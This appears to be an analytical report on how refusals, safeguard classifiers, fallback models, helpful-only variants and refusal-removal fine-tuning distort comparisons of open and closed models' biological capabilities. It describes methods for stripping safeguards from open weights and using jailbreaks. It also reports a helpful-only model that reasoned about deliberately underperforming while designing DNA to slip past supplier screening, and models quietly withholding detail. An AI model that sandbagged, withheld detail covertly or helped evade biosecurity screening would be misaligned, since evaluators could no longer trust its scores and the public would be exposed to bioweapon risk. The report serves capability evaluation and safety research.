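Marking these refusals as wrong would put Qwen 57 points ahead of GPT-5.4. That could be very misleading, since the close-to-launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored zero under the same rule, even though its helpful-only counterpart set the record.

A published table may leave such models out. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested whether 15 models could use specialised biological AI tools in a dual-use protein-design workflow. ABLE has one planning task and eight execution tasks, such as finding a protein's structure, choosing a design tool and ranking finished designs. All nine are done on a computer. Each model tried each task ten times and scored from 0 to 1 on each attempt.

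Seven closed models, four from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, refused every attempt. They are missing from the main results, which cover four closed and four open-weight models. Cai and colleagues conclude that the open models did worse on most tasks than the two highest-scoring closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. But the seven that refused include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both newer than Claude Sonnet 4. If either would have outscored those two, the published results understate the gap between the open models and the best closed ones.

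Refusals also affect the scores of open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused 70 percent of attempts on two of the tasks and 40 percent on the task of choosing a design tool. It got full marks on the six attempts at choosing a tool that it didn't refuse. Cai and colleagues list this result as 1.00 in their table of scores, which leaves refusals out, and as 0.6 in their table of success rates, which divides by all ten attempts. A reader who took a closed model's number from one table and the open model's from the other would be comparing results that treat refusals differently.

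Deciding whether to exclude other kinds of failed attempts is harder. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 often stopped before finishing a task, without calling a tool or following up on their own plan. Cai and colleagues give both models a second set of scores that excludes these attempts. On the task of generating new protein variants, DeepSeek's score rises from 0.29 to 0.97 and Kimi's from 0.48 to 0.96. The best closed model and a group of 11 human specialists each scored 0.86, so excluding the early stops moves both open models from below the closed model to above it.

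The adjusted scores rest on only three attempts for DeepSeek and five for Kimi. Closed models also still lead after the adjustment on the task of ranking finished designs, where DeepSeek rises from 0.38 to 0.64 but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.92. Cai and colleagues mention that two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, also stopped early, but they give adjusted scores only for the two open models.

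An early stop is a fault in how the model behaves as an agent, not a safeguard, and it would hold back anyone who left the model to run unattended. A user who noticed it could start again and would probably get results closer to the adjusted score. How to score early stops therefore depends on which user the evaluator has in mind. Either way, adjusting for one model's refusals while counting another's early stops as failures favours the first model.

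### Refusals that contain answers

All of these calculations assume that a refused attempt shows nothing about what the model can do. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 on ABLE show that this is often false. SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times, and the model refused most attempts on the majority of tasks. On several tasks, its average mark was higher than the share of attempts without a refusal, which would be impossible if refused attempts earned nothing. In the planning task, every attempt contained a refusal, but many still met criteria for the original request.

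The model typically declined, suggested a safer task and then carried out that task in a way that also satisfied the original request. When asked to choose a design tool, it declined to recommend one for the stated purpose, then listed suitable tools as general information, and the list included correct answers. When asked to prepare a structure file, it sometimes refused but kept working with the software and finished some or all of the task.

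SecureBio's corrected score for ABLE excludes every attempt with a refusal statement, including the ones that succeeded. It therefore discards direct evidence of ability. A better lower bound keeps whatever marks the model earned. If p is the average mark on refused attempts, the bound becomes

(1 − r)a + rp.

In the planning task, r is 1 and there is no corrected score, but p still gives a minimum for what the model can do.

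This also means that "raw" can have two meanings. SecureBio's raw score for ABLE includes the marks that GPT-5.5 earned after refusing, but its score across all ABC-Bench samples counts each refusal as zero. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23 percent of the DNA-screening samples but typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway, so that score is lower than it would be if those answers were marked.

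Even the refusal rate depends on a judgement about what counts as a refusal. Liu and colleagues count a sample as refused if the provider's interface returns a refusal, or if the agent cites safety concerns and submits nothing or only a partial answer. They used a language model to search the transcripts for the second kind. The corrected score therefore excludes a partial answer that cites safety concerns, but is still lowered by an equally incomplete answer that doesn't mention them.

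### Answers that hold something back

Partial answers, like those Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in *RefusalBench*, cause the opposite problem. The model appears to comply but leaves out the useful part, so its caution looks like a lack of knowledge.

SecureBio saw this behaviour when three of its specialists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions of GPT-5.5. The models often moved a sensitive question to a conceptual level and withheld practical detail. They sometimes announced this, for instance by promising to keep to ethics, policy and risk assessment, but not always. In one case, GPT-5.4 explained that it was avoiding an answer that would make someone more capable of causing harm, while GPT-5.5 only pointed to other legitimate sources. A program that searches for safety statements could detect the first reply and miss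 the second. The models refused so often in two of the specialists' own fields of virology that those specialists found it difficult to judge how much the models knew about them.

The upper bound no longer holds if a model withholds detail, because it assumes that the model did its best on every question it answered. Suppose that GPT-5.5's 53.2 percent on World-Class Biology is its raw score, and that it scored zero on another 10 percent of the questions, an invented figure, because it gave deliberately vague answers. Its highest possible score would then be 68.1 percent instead of 58.1, and the refusal rate would not include the extra ten points.

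The format of the test determines how serious the problem is. The Virology Capabilities Test uses a multiple-response format, so a model cannot give a vague reply. World-Class Biology and the planning task in ABLE both ask for free-form answers, so withheld detail directly lowers the score. A closed model that scores well on multiple-response tests but unexpectedly badly on free-form ones may be withholding detail, or it may just be worse at writing complete answers.

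Better grading would help with some of this. An evaluator can grade the content of every reply, even if it includes a refusal, and SecureBio plans to add response quality to its BioTIER benchmark. But no grader can give credit for knowledge that a model doesn't include in its reply, which is one reason SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training.

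## Which version of the closed model should be tested?

Some closed models now come in a version for vetted customers, in addition to the public release, the filters-off version and the helpful-only model. Evaluators need to test the public release if they want to compare what the public can get, and one of the other versions if they want to compare what the models can do.

### The released version

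Anyone with an account can test the released version. Its score measures how much help an ordinary customer gets, but not what the model could have done with the requests its safeguards blocked.

With some recent products, it isn't obvious which model produced the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Fable 5, the public configuration, has extra classifiers that react to several topics, including biology and chemistry. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, a different model answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the app notifies the user. The API blocks the request by default, but developers can opt in to the same fallback.

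The choice of version could change a biology score a lot. On Anthropic's test of finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols, Mythos 5 scored 66.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 59.6 percent. Suppose Fable 5's classifiers blocked half of the questions (an invented figure), and that those questions were no harder than the rest. Fable 5 would score about 33 percent if blocked questions counted as wrong and about 63 percent if Opus 4.8 answered them as the fallback, but neither score would measure what Fable 5's weights can do.

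Fallback could also raise a score. Anthropic released a similar pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, and used Claude Opus 5 as Fable 5.1's fallback in its health tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that pair reports results on BioMysteryBench, which tests whether models can draw conclusions from unprocessed biological data. On the problems that human experts had failed to solve, Opus 5 scored 51.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 44.1 percent. If the classifiers stopped all of these problems and Opus 5 answered them instead, the public Fable 5.1 would outscore the less restricted Mythos 5.1. The API's response shows when fallback has happened, so an evaluator can at least record which model answered each question.

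### Filters off and vetted access

A filters-off score shows what the model does when only its trained refusals limit it. Those refusals can still spoil a test, as they did when GPT-5.5 refused most attempts at most of the ABLE protein-design tasks. The tester also needs the filters off for every closed model in the comparison. SecureBio found it difficult to compare GPT-5.5 directly with GPT-5.4 in open-ended conversation because the two had different guardrails.

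A vetted-access version is a product with relaxed safeguards for approved customers. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to partners that defend critical software. Anthropic also relaxes Mythos 5.1's biology safeguards for people and organisations in its Life Sciences Verification Program. Testing a vetted-access version measures what an approved scientist can get from the model. Unlike many test versions, it is a finished model that people use.

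Mythos 5.1 is not a helpful-only model, though Anthropic's wording can suggest that it is. Anthropic writes in one place that the model "has no safeguards" and in another that it has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1. The second description fits the evidence better, since Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic also found that refusals lowered scores on some of its virology tests, and used a helpful-only version for several of them.

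Comparing Fable with Mythos could still isolate the effect of the safeguards unusually well. The two have identical weights, so any difference between their scores beyond chance must come from the safeguards, including the fallback model. Anthropic publishes scores for both configurations on coding and computer use. The two configurations of the first model scored within half a point of each other on two sets of software problems and tied on a test of operating a computer. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. In 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task.

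Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent on Terminal-Bench by itself, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If the interrupted attempts had been typical, fallback should have put Fable 5 about 1.1 points below Mythos 5 (20.9 percent of 5.3), but the actual difference was 3.7 points. The interrupted tasks may have been harder for Opus 4.8 than the others, or it may have done worse when continuing work that another model had begun. Some of the difference could also be due to chance.

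The published life-science scores are for Mythos 5 only, so they don't measure how much Fable 5's safeguards reduce its performance in biology. Opus 4.8's scores on the same tests give a rough idea of the reduction if every task fell back to Opus 4.8, assuming it would answer as it did in Anthropic's tests. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Loss if every task falls back |
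|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a biomolecule's function from its structure | 87.2 | 79.0 | 8.2 |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 66.7 | 59.6 | 7.1 |
| BioMysteryBench, problems that experts could not solve | 46.1 | 40.0 | 6.1 |
| BioMysteryBench, problems that experts solved | 83.9 | 80.4 | 3.5 |
| SpatialBench Verified (gene activity mapped across tissue) | 69.2 | 66.6 | 2.6 |
| SingleCellBench (gene activity in single cells) | 59.3 | 58.2 | 1.1 |

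The public version might therefore lose 1 to 8 points on tests like these when fallback is used. It could score zero if there is no fallback and the evaluator counts blocks as wrong.

### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model gives the most direct estimate of what a closed model can do in a dangerous field, because refusals can hide both a model's abilities and its limits. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign, the fully trained model refused. Tests of the helpful-only version were needed to show that the model was well below the level required to run one autonomously.

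Refusals left a biology result similarly unclear in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. One multiple-choice test covers the tacit knowledge needed at each stage of making a biological weapon. GPT-5.2 Thinking did worse than earlier models because it refused more questions. Like every other model tested, it scored below the experts' consensus baseline of 80 percent, but it would have scored 83.33 percent if all its refusals had counted as passes. The result therefore does not show whether the model knows more than the experts' consensus. Testing a version that answered every question could have settled this.

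Developers make helpful-only models in two main ways. They can leave out refusal examples when they turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or they can take a model that already refuses and train it further to comply. Anthropic says it has trained the harmlessness safeguards out of its helpful-only variants. Either method produces different weights from the public model's, so a helpful-only model can differ from the public one in more than how often it refuses.

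The helpful-only version may come from an earlier stage of training than the final model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot in its expert red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons. An early snapshot lacks whatever the model learns afterwards, including any final tuning that makes it better at using tools or following instructions, so its score would usually be too low. Anthropic expected the snapshot's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but did not compare the two directly.

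Training a model to comply may also affect the quality of its work. Experts who worked with the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 found scaling errors of tenfold or more, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic saw some of these problems in the ordinary Mythos 5.1 too, but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only version. If so, the helpful-only version's score underestimates what the public model could do without its refusals.

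The training doesn't always remove all reluctance, either. Anthropic had another of its models grade 2,440 test transcripts, including 1,700 from the helpful-only Mythos 5's biology tests, for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. A researcher read the nine transcripts it flagged, eight of which came from the helpful-only model. In two of those eight, the model was designing DNA fragments to get past suppliers' screening, and its reasoning included an intention not to try too hard to evade it. In the other six, it considered refusing but went ahead.

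Eight in 1,700 is about 0.5 percent, and Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to affect its conclusions significantly. However, the check mostly detects reluctance that the model expresses in its reasoning or answer, so it could miss a model that gives a worse answer without expressing reluctance.

A developer could check how well a helpful-only model represents the public one by comparing their scores on the questions the public model answers. Suppose the public model refuses 30 percent of a test and gets 80 percent of the rest right. If the helpful-only model gets 79 percent of those answered questions right, the two seem about equally capable, and its score on the refused questions is a reasonable estimate of what the public model would have scored there. If it gets 60 percent of the refused questions right, the public model's full score would be about 74 percent (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60). If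 the helpful-only model instead gets 70 percent of the answered questions right, its training or its age has lowered its score by about ten points, and its score on the refused questions is probably too low as well.

Anthropic's two cards contain biology results from both helpful-only and final versions, but mostly on different tests. Anthropic tested the final Mythos 5 on designing RNA sequences and predicting the behaviour of viral shells, tasks that models tend not to refuse. The 5.1 card is less clear about which version was used for each test. Anthropic writes that all the evaluations in its risk section used the final Mythos 5.1, then a few pages later that several of the scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. A reader comparing Mythos 5.1 with an open model on the Virology Capabilities Test therefore can't be sure which version of Mythos 5.1 produced the score.

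### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had access to two American companies' models with the filters off. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, compared these models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

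For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. It downloaded the open models and ran them on its own cloud servers, so no other host's filters could affect the results. Every model kept its model-level safeguards. CAISI did not test helpful-only versions of the closed models or versions of the open models with their safeguards removed.

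This is a sensible match for general science, because ordinary exam questions should rarely trigger trained refusals in any of the models. CAISI reports two such tests. FrontierScience covers physics, chemistry and biology, and CAISI used the part based on international science olympiads. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the same subjects. The scores are percentages, with standard errors.

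| Model | Weights | FrontierScience | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 90.9 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 91.4 ± 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 90.4 ± 2.1 |

The best closed model led GLM-5.2 by 8.5 points on FrontierScience and by 4.1 on GPQA Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8. Treating the scores as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 16.6 points for the FrontierScience lead and an interval that includes zero for the GPQA Diamond lead. These intervals are probably too wide because the models answered the same questions, but the data are hardly enough to estimate the gap precisely.

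CAISI's results support even weaker conclusions about biology. None of its nine capability benchmarks is devoted to biology, and CAISI does not break down its two science scores by subject. A model could do well on both science tests mainly by answering physics and chemistry questions. Neither test covers the laboratory troubleshooting that specialist virology tests measure.

CAISI gave the models a private set of sensitive biological questions to test safeguards. It ran the American models with the filters that public users get and added no filters to the open models. Other models graded whether each response fully complied with the request, and CAISI measured what share of the relevant keywords each response contained. GLM-5.2 complied much more often and gave more detail than the American models, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models tested.

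CAISI did not grade accuracy, so a wrong answer with the right keywords could score as high as a correct one. The result shows that GLM-5.2 answers more readily than the public versions of the American models, but even together with the models' similar science scores, it does not show that GLM-5.2 has as much biological knowledge.

CAISI measured both ability and willingness in cybersecurity using ExploitBench, in which models try to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. With filters off, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. On ten of the tasks, CAISI also ran models with the safeguards that apply to public users and counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or its filters blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Similar tests in biology would show how much a closed model can do and how much of that ability the public can use.

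Adding a virology test under the same settings would not be enough, because trained refusals could lower the models' scores by different amounts. In public testing, GLM 5.2 refused about a third of the prompts that SecureBio thinks models should refuse, and Opus 4.8 refused about 95 percent. Some of Opus 4.8's refusals may have come from filters that CAISI's access would remove. CAISI also tried public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, but these often made GLM 5.2's answers less detailed. An evaluator therefore can't rely on jailbreaks to show what a model would do without its refusals.

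The safeguards test also provides some evidence about why Kimi K2.6 refused 95 percent of prompts in *RefusalBench*, where it ran on an unnamed host. CAISI lists a self-hosted Kimi K2.6 among the models in its security and safeguards tests. If the biology part included Kimi, it complied more often than GLM-5.2, which would support the view that most of the *RefusalBench* refusals came from the host. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two tests used different questions.

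### Who can test which version

Developers have good reasons not to share helpful-only models. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to those capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Each outside tester with a helpful-only version could also give attackers another way to get access. But if only the developer can run that version, nobody else can check the developer's claims about what the model can do, and the developer has a commercial interest in the results.

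Some outside evaluators get access to versions other than the public release. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic runs most of its tests itself but also has external evaluators test models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The developer decides who gets which version and for how long. Researchers without such an arrangement have to use the public release, and if they count refusals as wrong answers, they tend to underestimate the closed model's lead.

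A developer's own comparisons can have the opposite bias, because it tests its rivals' models as an outsider. On its test of fixing laboratory protocols, Anthropic reports 70.2 percent for Mythos 5.1, 58.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says the rival models had at least as much network access as Claude, but it does not say whether their providers' filters were on or how it scored refusals. If filters blocked some of the questions, part of Mythos 5.1's lead comes from its more permissive safeguards. Neither card's life-science results include an open-weight model.

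As a compromise, the evaluator could write the test and the developer could run it on the restricted version. Anthropic already does this with the Virology Capabilities Test, and SecureBio could run the same test on open models. But both would have to run it the same way. When Anthropic updated its implementation of the test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these changes meaningful, but they are large enough to create or hide a small gap between a closed model and an open one.

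## What happens to an open model's score when its refusals are removed or it is trained on biology?

Removing an open model's refusals raises its score even if the model has learned nothing, because it now answers questions it used to refuse. Training on biology can also improve the quality of its answers, and removing refusals badly can make them worse. Comparing scores from before and after the changes does not separate these effects.

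### More answers or better answers

Suppose that the grader marks refusals as wrong. As before, let r be the share of questions that the released model refuses and q the accuracy it would have had on them. Let F be the score the released model would get if it answered everything, and F′ the score of the altered model, which refuses nothing. The released model then scores F − rq, so the alteration changes the score by

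F′ − (F − rq) = rq + (F′ − F).

The term rq is the gain from answering more questions, and F′ − F is the gain from answering them better, which is negative if the alteration has damaged the model. For example, if a model refuses 30 percent of a test's questions and would have got 60 percent of those right, removing its refusals adds 18 points. If training on biology also raises its full score from 62 to 67, the total gain is 23 points, but only 5 of them reflect new ability.

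When a model's refusals are removed, the additional questions it answers can't raise its score by more than its refusal rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6 percent of the high-risk prompts that Marshall and colleagues gave it, so answering the questions it had refused would add less than 6 percentage points to its score, even on a test made up entirely of such prompts.

Removing refusals can raise scores more for models with stronger safeguards, though often by less than their refusal rates on dangerous prompts suggest. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI, refused 65 percent of the same high-risk prompts but only 4.9 percent of attempts on World-Class Biology. It scored 37.9 percent there with refusals marked wrong, and would have scored 42.8 percent if it had answered every refused question correctly. That is still below Qwen 3.8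 Max at 43.4 percent and Kimi K3 at 47.9 percent, so removing Beam's refusals could not by itself have put it ahead of either. However, Reflection AI counted only explicit unwillingness as a refusal, so the 4.9 percent leaves out any answers that Beam kept deliberately vague.

### Accuracy times compliance

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research group FAR.AI, offers software for testing open models before and after their refusals are removed. It removes them either by further training or by editing the weights directly. It then estimates the model's "effective dangerous capabilities" with a simple product:

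effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a knowledge test × compliance rate.

The safety gap is the product after removal minus the product before it.

For biology, the accuracy comes from WMDP-Bio, part of a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge that is also useful for weapons. The toolkit scores whichever of A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability. The model doesn't have to write anything, so this gives an answer even for a model that would have refused. Anyone with the weights can do this, but the provider of a closed model may not reveal the probabilities.

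The compliance rate comes from 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, which the researchers generated with a DeepSeek model. Another language model judges whether each reply complies. Nobody checks whether the replies are correct, and the researchers deliberately published no answers.

The product has the same form as the raw score (1 − r)a, because the compliance rate is 1 − r, but here the two factors are measured on different questions. The product equals the chance of a correct answer to a dangerous question only if the model is as accurate on the dangerous questions it agrees to answer as on harmless multiple-choice ones. The researchers acknowledge that their measure is too high if models are less accurate on dangerous questions. That seems likely for practical requests, because writing a workable procedure is harder than picking one of four options.

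The researchers tested five Llama-3 models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and five Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. All ten are old by 2026 standards. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95 percent. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose with size, from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing refusals hardly affected accuracy. The safety gap therefore widened with model size in both families.

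For simplicity, the table assumes that both Llama models complied with 5 percent of requests before their refusals were removed and 95 percent afterward. These round figures are enough to show where the trend comes from. The last row uses accuracy corrected for guessing, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the questions right.

| | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 405 billion parameters |
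|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Product at 5 percent compliance | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Product at 95 percent compliance | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Safety gap, corrected for guessing | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Compliance is the same for both models in this calculation, so the difference between their safety gaps comes entirely from their knowledge. A large model's safeguards hide more because the model has more knowledge. An evaluator who tested only the original models would have missed this, because those models' products stayed low at almost every size.

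A small safety gap can also mean that a model had weak safeguards when it was released. Llama-3.3-70B complied with many more dangerous requests as released than the other Llama models did, which makes its gap smaller. A model with no safeguards would have a gap of zero. To compare open models with closed ones, evaluators need the product after the safeguards are removed, or preferably a direct score on the test in question. The trend with size is more reliable than any single value, but it is based on two model families with fairly ordinary refusal training. A model with safeguards designed to resist tampering might show a smaller gap, although the researchers cite later work that found such safeguards brittle.

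### When removal damages the model

The toolkit's stable WMDP-Bio scores suggest that removing refusals leaves a model's knowledge intact. In the same study, however, the researchers also gave the Llama models 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the written answers. Models that had lost their refusals through further training typically scored 10 to 30 points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Models with directly edited weights did about as well as before.

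This damage didn't show up in multiple-choice accuracy. An altered model could therefore keep its score on a test like WMDP-Bio but score lower on World-Class Biology, which requires written answers, or on an agent task with many steps.

Directly editing a model to remove its refusals can also lower its scores. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports the effect on four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers tested the edited models on competition mathematics, the science questions of GPQA Diamond and a set of hard reasoning puzzles. The models did worse in all but two cases, typically losing 5 to 30 percent of their original score, so a score of 60 percent would drop to between 42 and 57 percent. The researchers suggest that refusal and general ability partly share the same internal representations, so that removing refusals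 also impairs ability.

The two studies disagree about direct editing, possibly because they tested different kinds of tasks. Answering a trivia question is mostly recall, whereas a reasoning model works through many steps, and a slight disturbance at each one can add up. If so, editing would probably lower scores most on biology tests that need long reasoning or tool use, though neither study tested this.

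Damage from removing refusals can also completely hide the effect of the refusals themselves. For example, a hypothetical model would score 60 percent if it answered every question. As released, it refuses 15 percent of the questions, which are no harder than the rest, so it scores 51 percent. Removing its refusals makes it answer every question but also reduces the share it gets right by 15 percent, from 60 to 51 percent. An evaluator who compared the two scores of 51 percent would wrongly conclude that refusals had made no difference.

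As with a helpful-only model, the evaluator can check whether removing refusals damaged the model by comparing the two versions on the questions both answered. If it did, the evaluator can use the released model's results on those questions and the altered model's results on the rest. In the example, the released model contributes 51 points and the altered one about 8, for a total of about 59, close to the true score of 60.

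Removing a model's refusals sometimes does little measurable damage to its capabilities. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals without lowering its GPQA score, but they had OpenAI's staff and equipment. When an outsider alters a model quickly, a low score may reflect the quality of the alteration more than the limits of the model.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues made the most thorough published attempt to find out how capable in biology an attacker could make an open model. OpenAI wanted to know this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of an open model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including further training.

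The assumed attacker has expert staff, a seven-figure computing budget, strong training infrastructure and the ability to collect biology data. The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the team used the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers would have anything as good, so the test favored the attacker in this respect.

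The team made two altered versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, from a nearly finished copy. The team removed the refusals from both and also trained one on biology problems with a web browser, teaching it to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing raised biology scores substantially. The training problems came from public question sets and OpenAI's own collections. The team added laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors because, in early experiments, the model had fallen furthest short of human experts at finding such errors.

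With both versions, the team could separate the effect of refusals from the effect of training. It compared them with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3. The helpful-only o3 represented what an attacker might get from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards.

OpenAI ran four tests internally. In the table, "fine-tuned" means the version with both changes.

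| Test | Questions | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against helpful-only o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80 percent (experts' consensus) | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Short answers about faulty protocols | 54 percent (80th percentile of experts) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
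| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about stages of making a biological weapon | About 20 percent | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers about 52 unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Significantly better |

For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, specialists with doctorates wrote down protocols that they had used themselves and that weren't available online, then described what would go wrong if someone did a step incorrectly. This keeps a model with a browser from looking up the answers. The original protocols for ProtocolQA are online, so the team blocked the sites that host them.

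Refusals had the largest effect on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored 0.0 because it refused and the altered model scored above the expert baseline. The other three tests use harmless questions as proxies, which the released model seldom refused, so removing its refusals could add little to those scores.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. Training on biology seems to have contributed less. The researchers had expected targeted improvements in high-risk areas but no dramatic shifts in general abilities, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive training of the same kind before release. On finding errors in protocols, the skill they targeted most directly, the fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts.

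Even the modest gains from biology training may partly reflect practice for the tests. Some of the training material came from a collaboration with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that worked on two of the four internal tests. Wallace and colleagues don't say that the training material overlapped with the test questions, but a model can learn the style of a test without seeing its questions. TroubleshootingBench is less likely to have this problem because its protocols were new.

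SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI: the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 101 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, and an earlier, 70-question version of World-Class Biology. On average across these tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this part of the study.

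OpenAI had cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's original training data by about half, so an attacker might hope to improve the model by putting it back. To estimate how much the cut had weakened the model, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not undergone the same cut, after training both to stop refusing. gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. That suggests restoring the material would bring no quick gain, although the team lists further training on the missing documents among the things that might still raise the score. The team also tried having the model answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer, but this didn't help.

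OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this training, gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" level in biology, at which a model could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. In the model card, OpenAI also judged that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the tests.

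The Safety Advisory Group's conclusion depends partly on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below High, because o3 was the model used for comparison. It also depends on how hard the team tried. Wallace and colleagues say that they used little training data and a simple scaffold, so a better-equipped attacker might have achieved more.

### The rivals that got no training

Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, because they lacked the capacity to do so for every model. They also did not give these rivals the same tools as their own model. They acknowledge that this understates the rivals' worst case, but they partly corrected for it. When rivals refused questions in Gryphon Free Response, the team used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. It also tested DeepSeek R1 with browsing, and Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial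 product that appears to combine R1 with web search.

By the formula for the measured gap, the unequal treatment inflates gpt-oss's lead by the rival's elicitation loss minus gpt-oss's own. The size of this error depends on the test. Most of gpt-oss's gains came from the browser and the removal of refusals, so R1 with browsing had already received an important part of the treatment. The remaining lead of 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests is probably closer to the true lead than the gap with R1 without a browser would be. But if biology training and practice with the browser would also have added 5 points to R1, gpt-oss had no true lead.

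This weakens the finding that fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology, because it was the only open model tested that had this training. It also casts doubt on the suggestion that the release might add slightly to what open models could do, since the difference in training could explain even a slight gain.

The study also can't show how dangerous open models as a group could have been made in August 2025. On the tacit knowledge test, Kimi K2 without any malicious fine-tuning did about as well as fine-tuned gpt-oss, which scored one point above o3. With the same training, Kimi K2 might have beaten o3 by more. The conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High can't be applied to rival open models whose worst case nobody measured.

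The finding that gpt-oss did not substantially advance the open-weight frontier still holds, and if anything is stronger, because the unequal treatment favoured gpt-oss. It still came out only slightly ahead on most tests, and a fairer test would have shrunk its lead. Wallace and colleagues likewise argue that most differences in set-up should help their model, so a rival that does better despite them is more capable. They also compared the released gpt-oss without browsing with the other open models, which is a more equal match, and found another open model at or near its level on most tests.

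The exception is TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss outscored the other open models tested by a statistically significant margin even before malicious fine-tuning, so the extra training can't explain its lead. On this one test, the released model may well have been better than any other open model available at the time.

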